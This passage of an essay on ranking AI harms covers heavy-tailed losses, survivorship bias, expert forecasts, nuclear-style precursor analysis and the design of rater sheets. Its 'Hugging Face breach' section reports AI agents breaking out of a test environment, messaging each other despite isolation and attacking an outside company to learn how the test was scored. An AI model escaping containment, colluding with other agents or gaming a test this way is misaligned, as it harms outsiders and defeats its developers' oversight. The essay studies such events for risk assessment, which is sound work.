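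Such estimates are worth taking seriously despite their faults, mainly because a frequency table can leave out most of the harm. Suppose scams cost $1 million each and occur 1,000 times a year, for a total of $1 billion a year. A second harm costs $500 billion but occurs once a century on average, which works out to $5 billion a year. A ten-year record has a 90 per cent chance of containing no case of the second harm, so a ranking based on that record would usually put the smaller problem first.

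The same thing can happen within a single type of harm if its losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Wars and earthquakes follow this pattern. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is

(m / x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.1, the costliest one in a thousand cases account for about 53 per cent of all losses. A database of 500 cases would have a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them. Its average loss would probably be much too low, even if every entry were correct.

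It is unknown whether AI harms have such a heavy tail, though severity ratings could at least show which recorded harms are unusual. Giudici and colleagues used the tracker's ratings to measure how concentrated each type of harm is across levels of severity. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms scored highest, and the researchers suggest examining these more closely. Their ranking gives more weight to some harms with few incidents, but like any index based on recorded cases, it can't show how large an unrecorded disaster would be.

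A second problem is that people can look back only on histories they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the most destructive events seem rarer than they are. For example, if a catastrophe hit 100 of 1,000 planets with intelligent life and wiped out the inhabitants of 90, only ten of the 910 planets still inhabited would have a catastrophe in their past. The survivors would estimate the risk at 1.1 per cent, although it was 10 per cent.

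In general, if a catastrophe has probability P and leaves no observers with probability Q, the share of surviving observers who find one in their past is

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

As Q approaches 1, this share approaches zero no matter how large P is. Ćirković and his colleagues had asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes in mind. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes their conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the historical record doesn't create this bias.

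Whoever is right, the effect hardly matters for most of what the MIT study calls a catastrophe. An event that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity alive to record it, so Q would be close to zero. The argument does apply to human extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

### Experts and vivid scenarios

These arguments explain why a count of zero is weak evidence of safety, but they don't give a probability to use instead. Experts with no past cases to count may rely on the scenarios they can most easily imagine, as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did when they estimated how many different committees could be formed from a group of people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its severity thresholds may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social and economic change.

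The results only partly fit that explanation. Weapons and cyberattacks are vivid and came near the top, but so did power centralisation, which is harder to picture. The panel also gave environmental harm and unemployment more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, even with practical precautions. If vividness were the only influence, these slow harms should have been rated lower, although experts may find them vivid because they read and write about them regularly.

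The selection of participants could also have raised the estimates. Some experts volunteered, and people who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer a long survey about its risks. Each expert judged the risks closest to their own work. The researchers chose specialists for their technical knowledge but note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record.

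Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because one tournament defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. The researchers consider their estimates broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose, since estimates of 20 per cent and 2 per cent would meet it but could justify very different policies.

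Vasco Grilo raised a different objection when Slattery (2026), one of the study's lead researchers, announced the study in an online post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them because it is now part of almost everything.

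His question matters most for risks that existed before AI. Suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 2030, and that attackers will use AI in nearly every large attack by then. They could correctly put the chance of an "AI-enabled cyberattack" of that size at almost 20 per cent, even if the chance of an attack without AI would have been 18 per cent. A rater choosing between rules for AI and better network security would need to know that AI added only two percentage points.

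The objection is weaker for harms that could hardly happen without AI, such as a system that copies itself and evades its developers' control. It also isn't evidence that the panel made this mistake. To find out whether it did, researchers could ask similar experts how likely the harm is from any source, and how likely it would be if AI stopped improving.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already made a more general case against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a good probability estimate needs either a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory of how the event would happen. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have neither, so they rest on personal judgement. A forecaster's success with ordinary questions also does not show skill at judging very rare events, because forecasts of 1 per cent and one in a million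 will both usually look right.

Their argument is strongest against treating 21.5 per cent as a measurement. It is less persuasive as a reason to ignore the panel, because a government that rejects every estimate still has to decide how much to spend on precautions. The panel's definition of catastrophe also includes events much less extreme than extinction, and for some of these, such as very costly cyberattacks, smaller cases provide at least a partial record.

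Smaller cases exist for weapons too. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* quotes an expert who believed that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war in Ukraine. The range is so wide that the estimate is closer to a guess than a count, but it suggests that some harms with no recorded case above the chosen threshold have already occurred on a smaller scale.

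### Estimating accidents from near misses

Nuclear regulators also have to estimate the risk of accidents that almost never happen, and they do it partly by studying events that could have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. When something goes wrong at a reactor, analysts mark the failed equipment in a model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and allowed damage to the core. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

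In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. No accident followed, so the event would not appear in a count of accidents, but the Commission's analysts put the probability of core damage at about six in a thousand.

Precursors can produce a rough accident rate without any accidents:

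accidents per year ≈ precursors per year × average chance that a precursor becomes an accident

If a country's reactors had ten precursors a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing core damage, the expected rate would be one accident per 1,000 years. The method depends on the probability of core damage after a precursor, which engineers can estimate because they know how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Their estimate can still miss a sequence of failures that nobody put in the model.

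People without such a model often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to assess a manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it succeeded only because a lucky alignment of the sun kept a fault from ruining it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, even though the manager made the same decisions in every version. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk.

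The description of a near miss can reverse this effect. In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people became less cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that the system had withstood, and more cautious when it looked like one that had almost happened. The same event can therefore reassure or alarm a rater depending on how it is described, even though the description doesn't change the probability of a disaster.

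### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest recent candidate for an AI precursor is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had been exchanging messages. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

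The breach counts as an incident because it harmed a company, and was a near miss only relative to a much worse outcome. It shows that containment can fail at a leading developer, that many agents can work together without permission, and that an ordinary goal such as a better test score can lead to an attack on outsiders. Before July, someone could reasonably have called these possibilities speculative.

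It doesn't show how close the agents came to a catastrophe. To kill a million people, they would have needed to get into systems that can kill on that scale, keep their access and defeat whoever tried to stop them, and they would presumably have needed a reason to do so. Nobody has a tested model of those steps like the one engineers have for a reactor. With ten such breaches a year, a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from each would make the annual risk 0.1 per cent, while a one in 100 chance would make it almost 10 per cent.

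The test conditions make the breach harder to interpret. The agents were being tested on hacking, so they were more likely to attack something than agents that book flights or write reports. But companies run such tests because they expect to contain the results. Thompson lists the definition of a near miss as an open question. Until people agree on one, nobody can say how many events like this occur each year.

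A near miss can be more informative than a record without catastrophes. Suppose a rater expects a serious breach of containment in 90 per cent of years if the panel's high estimate is right, and in 30 per cent if the sceptic's low estimate is right. A year with a breach should then triple her odds in favour of the panel's estimate, while four years without a catastrophe should multiply her odds in favour of the sceptic's by only 1.2. But if she thinks such breaches are equally likely under both estimates, because escaping from a test has little to do with causing mass harm, a breach shouldn't change her odds.

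## Designing an elicitation that shows frequencies with their errors

People may remember a harm because they have good reason to care about it, for example because its victims were helpless. An elicitation (any organised exercise that collects people's judgements) should correct their mistakes about how often harms happen without dismissing those reasons.

### Public fear as error or as value

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's health worries with its own experts' views. Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear* (2001) reports that the public's top five concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated high. Indoor radon, which the experts rated high, was among the public's lowest concerns.

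Sunstein was reviewing the collected papers of Paul Slovic, who had helped run the 1978 study of causes of death. Slovic argued that such gaps partly reflect values. Experts tend to count expected deaths, but the public also cares whether a risk is dreaded, potentially catastrophic, new, involuntary, hard to control, unfairly distributed or passed on to future generations. He called this a "rival rationality" that experts should respect. By his account, a rater could reasonably rank fake nude images of schoolchildren above a more common kind of financial loss, because the children didn't choose the risk and can't protect themselves from it.

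Sunstein thought that Slovic's evidence did not establish this conclusion. Researchers, not participants, came up with the factors, then asked participants to score each hazard on seven-point scales. Someone who already believed that a hazard killed many people may therefore have scored it badly on every factor. The factors also explained some rankings poorly. Of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth and marijuana 85th, though people choose to use both. Dread may be little more than another word for fear. People also often misjudged how many deaths a hazard caused, which could explain much of their disagreement with experts.

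He also drew on Howard Margolis, who argued that people often see a risk without seeing the benefits of accepting it. New York parents demanded that schools remove asbestos, then changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks. A sheet that lists only the harms of AI could give raters a similarly one-sided view.

Sunstein nevertheless conceded that experts who look only at the number of lives are "genuinely obtuse", and that policy should include the values people still hold after reflection. His dispute with Slovic was therefore mostly about how much of the public's fear consists of such values, and he admitted that nobody had yet measured this.

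Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, argued that rules about risk also endorse contested cultural values, which expert cost-benefit analysis can hide. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, added that a commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular fears as products of limited rationality. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that the cultural differences were largely a product of limited rationality. An organiser can't settle this dispute, but she can report the answers of different groups of raters alongside the average, so that a disagreement about values stays visible.

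### What a frequency may change

An organiser can separate facts from values by asking raters how often each harm occurs, how bad one case is, whether the victims could have avoided it, and how much effort it deserves. Seeing a frequency can change their answers about how often a harm occurs and how much effort it deserves, but not about how cruel or unfair a single case is.

Some of these values depend on facts that a count leaves out. Sunstein suggests replacing the label "involuntary" with two questions: whether people know about the risk, and how much they would have to give up to avoid it. A job applicant may not know that software screens her application, and could avoid it only by not applying to most large employers. An organiser could give raters these facts alongside the frequency.

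Asking raters for frequency estimates before showing them any figures also allows a version of a test that Sunstein proposed. If the raters who most overestimate a harm also give it the highest priority, and lower that priority after seeing the figure, their ranking probably rested on the error. If they accept the figure but keep the priority, it more likely reflects their values. The reasons raters give are weaker evidence than whether they change their ranking. In an experiment that Sunstein describes, people choosing between two identical items of clothing generally took the one on the left, then said they chose it for its better texture or colour.

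### How easily a ranking by counts reverses

Before showing raters any counts, the organiser should check how easily the order could be wrong. Suppose a database has C₁ cases of harm A and a smaller number, C₂, of harm B, with inclusion probabilities p₁ and p₂. The true numbers are about C₁/p₁ and C₂/p₂, so B is really the more common harm if

p₁ / p₂ > C₁ / C₂

An analyst can use this test without knowing either probability, because she only has to judge whether A could be that many times as likely to be recorded as B.

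| Harm with more entries | Harm with fewer entries | Recorded counts | Inclusion gap that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 567 and 314 | More than 1.8 |
| Malicious actors | Misinformation | 567 and 196 | More than 2.9 |
| Deepfakes, 2025 | Unsafe or violent content, 2025 | 179 and 37 | More than 4.8 |
| Malicious actors | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 567 and 24 | More than 23.6 |

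The 2025 figures come from the trade magazine Voice&Data, which reported how the news site Cybernews sorted the 346 incidents then in the AI Incident Database for that year. The other rows use the totals in MIT's tracker for June 2026.

News selection can easily produce a gap of 4.8. In the 1978 study, the *Register-Guard* reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, a ratio of 9.6, although suicide killed about 1.3 times as many Americans as homicide. Relative to the national totals, a homicide was about 12.5 times as likely as a suicide to appear in the newspaper. The corresponding gap between accidents and disease was about 99. Official reporting can also vary widely. In the drug safety studies, the middle half of the estimated reporting rates spanned a ninefold range.

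No published study appears to have measured how much more completely one kind of AI harm is recorded than another. For deepfakes and unsafe content, the difference depends heavily on what counts as a case. If every chatbot reply that encourages self-harm counts, nearly all cases stay in private conversations, while many deepfakes are made to be seen. Mengesha and colleagues' rough estimate of 4 million conversations with undesired responses in 2025 would mean more than 100,000 for each of the 37 recorded cases. If only deaths count, unsafe content could be better recorded than deepfakes, because a bereaved family may sue and attract headlines, while few fraud victims complain to anyone. The ranking could therefore be right for deaths but badly wrong for harmful replies.

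Severity can be added to the test. If s₁ and s₂ are the average severities of A and B, then B causes more total harm when

(p₁ / p₂) × (s₂ / s₁) > C₁ / C₂

A rater who thinks a case of unsafe content is three times as bad as a deepfake would need an inclusion gap of only about 1.6 to put unsafe content first. But severity ratings are also uncertain. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the harm in ten incidents, and their agreement was only 0.31, where 1 would be perfect.

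### What people do with ranges, caveats and blanks

An organiser who admits this much uncertainty may worry that raters will stop trusting the figures. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531. In one experiment, some people read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

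People noticed the range but trusted the number only slightly less. Across the online experiments, adding a range lowered trust by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence. Simply calling a figure "estimated" didn't make it seem less certain. An organiser should therefore express uncertainty in numbers wherever she can.

People can notice a range without taking its width into account. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, or changed the wording to match, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was didn't change significantly. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found an even weaker response in a British study of 2,309 people. Participants who read that the UK expected about 591 Covid deaths a day in the coming week, with a range of 371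 to 1,081, considered the figure no more uncertain than people who saw 591 alone.

In Kerr and colleagues' larger study, of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range made a hospitalisation figure seem slightly less certain. But the experiments measured trust and perceived uncertainty and included no ranking task, so they don't show whether a rater who sees two overlapping ranges will treat the harms as tied or just compare the midpoints.

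Raters will probably assume that an incident count with no quality label is good evidence. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of Covid. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted it less, and thought eye protection less effective, than people told nothing about its quality. Those told that it was high quality responded much like those told nothing.

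People can also be too trusting when information is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, studied a game in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders tended to withhold unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough when they received none. A rater could make the same mistake when a company publishes no rate for a harm.

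Missing data can make a hazard look safer than it is. *Meaning of Missing Values in Eyewitness Recall and Accident Records* describes the Avaluator, an avalanche safety guide used in Canadian training courses, whose developers excluded 82 per cent of accidents because the records were incomplete. In 77 per cent of the remaining accidents, at least five warning signs were present, so instructors taught that slopes with four or fewer were relatively safe. But the records were incomplete mainly because witnesses hadn't mentioned signs that were absent, so the developers had probably excluded many of the accidents on slopes with few signs.

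### A sheet for raters

These findings suggest that an organiser should give raters each figure with a range, the exposure behind it, its source and the known gaps in that source. Where the data can't support a range, the sheet should say "not measurable", because raters could mistake a blank for a low number. The example below uses figures from earlier sections, and its range for crashes reflects only the chance variation in a count of 64.

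| Harm | Frequency | Exposure | Source and known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi has a crash serious enough for a police report | 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles | About 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 2021 to 2024 | Compulsory reports. One company only, and researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough |
| A chatbot user appears to adopt a false belief or act on it | 0.045 to 0.052 per cent of conversations, before allowing for classifier errors | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations in December 2025 | Company data. One person checked 50 of the labels, so the true range could be much wider |
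| Software unfairly refuses someone credit | Not measurable. This does not mean rare | Number of automated decisions unknown | Applicants seldom learn that software was involved, and news reports miss most cases |

These rates have different units, so the sheet also needs yearly totals for the same population, with ranges that reflect uncertainty in both the rate and the exposure. If nobody can estimate a total, the organiser should leave it out and explain why.

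Raters may ignore the width of a range, so the organiser should also explain how that width affects the ranking. For the 2025 counts she could write, "Deepfakes have more recorded cases, but unsafe content is more common if deepfakes are at least five times as likely to be recorded." Raters then get the result of the sensitivity test without doing the arithmetic.

The sheet should also state the period each figure covers. In an older version of its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributed 35 per cent of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57 per cent of incidents from 2025. A rater who sees only the second figure could think that misuse has always accounted for most of the record.

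Harms with no recorded case need a separate question, because they would look like zeros if they were listed beside harms with counts. The organiser could ask raters to divide 100 points of effort between harms that have occurred and harms that haven't, and then to divide each share among the harms in that group. For the harms that haven't occurred, she could provide expert estimates, such as those from MIT's Delphi panel, with the definition of catastrophe beside them, and a short account of any near misses. Raters could then give a large share to catastrophes without having to pretend they are frequent.

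### An experiment to test for correction

The sheet could still fail, and researchers could test it by randomly assigning raters to four groups. One group would see raw incident counts, one would see adjusted rates with ranges in the form of the sheet, one would read case stories, and a control group would read neutral text without numbers for the same length of time. Before and after, all raters would estimate frequencies and rank priorities, and they would also say how confident they were. The researchers would use the control group to measure how much people change their answers merely because they are asked twice.

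The case stories would test how much a vivid account can sway raters. In an experiment by Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, students were willing to pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional story about cancer, according to Reason's *Fear Factor*.

The researchers would also need harms whose true frequency they know, such as causes of death. A tally of deaths reported in newspapers would stand in for the incident database. The adjusted group should see this tally after an imperfect correction, like the one an analyst would have to make for AI incidents. They must not see the mortality statistics, since they could then copy the right answers.

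For example, an analyst might guess that the *Register-Guard* was between 5 and 20 times as likely to report a homicide as a suicide. If it had reported suicides at the same rate as homicides, its 29 reported suicides would have been between 145 and 580, compared with 278 reported homicides. Either cause could therefore be more common, so raters who used the range properly would become less sure that homicide was, while those who used only the raw counts would wrongly become more sure.

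Researchers could score the results by counting the pairs of harms that each rater puts in the wrong order of frequency. They could also count how many of those errors rank the more heavily reported harm as more frequent.

| Result after seeing the figures | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| Fewer pairs in the wrong order, and the remaining errors don't lean towards heavily reported harms | The figures corrected the bias |
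| Rankings move towards the counts but get no closer to the truth | The bias moved from the rater's memory to the database |
| "Not measurable" harms lose priority without any evidence that they are rare | The bias moved to whatever nobody has measured |
| Frequency estimates improve but priorities stay the same | Values probably drive the priorities, or raters aren't applying what they learned |
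| Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't | The figures gave false reassurance |

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose raters compare ten harms, which form 45 pairs, and the average rater first gets 15 pairs wrong, nine of them by ranking the more heavily reported harm too high. After seeing raw counts, the average rater gets 12 wrong, 11 of them in that direction. The average rater would be more accurate, but the group's average ranking could become worse, because errors that everyone takes from the same database don't cancel out.

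The experiment would be affordable. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 1,570 across all four. Some of the effects that Schneider and colleagues found were about this size, and they paid each participant the equivalent of a dollar. A longer ranking task would cost more, as would adding a fifth group to compare "not measurable" with a blank. The researchers should also register their hypotheses and sample size beforehand, as Schneider and colleagues did, because rankings can be analysed in so many ways that one analysis could appear to show success.

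An elicitation that works for causes of death might not work for AI harms, because people know far more about illness than about credit-scoring software. The researchers should include a few AI harms that are measured independently of press reports, such as robotaxi crashes and sexual deepfakes of children, which UNICEF and its partners estimated by survey. These measures also have errors, so they would be a weaker benchmark than death certificates.

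### Asking experts instead

Instead of showing figures to the public, an organiser could use structured expert elicitation, in which specialists give ranges for uncertain quantities under fixed rules. In some versions, they first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. Experts can allow for gaps in the data that most raters have never heard of, and can give estimates for harms with no recorded case.

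The method needs much more time from people who are hard to recruit. If 20 experts spend eight hours each, that is 160 hours of work, not counting the time needed to write the questions and analyse the answers. MIT's Delphi study published its results about seven months after its last round, so an organiser could hardly repeat such a study every quarter to update her figures.

Experts also have biases that a larger panel may not remove. Sunstein reports Slovic's finding that industry toxicologists were far more optimistic about chemical risks than those in government or universities. The people who know most about AI incidents often work for the companies responsible for them. Specialists also have no special authority to decide whether unfairness to a few people matters more than a small loss to many.

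Experts would be more useful for estimating the inclusion probabilities on which the sensitivity test depends. An organiser could ask people who investigate fraud, treat suicidal patients or audit credit software how many of every 1,000 cases they expect to reach the press. Members of the public would then use the resulting ranges to rank the harms. If the experts' answers for a harm differ too much to settle its place in the order, the organiser should tell raters on the sheet that the order is unknown.
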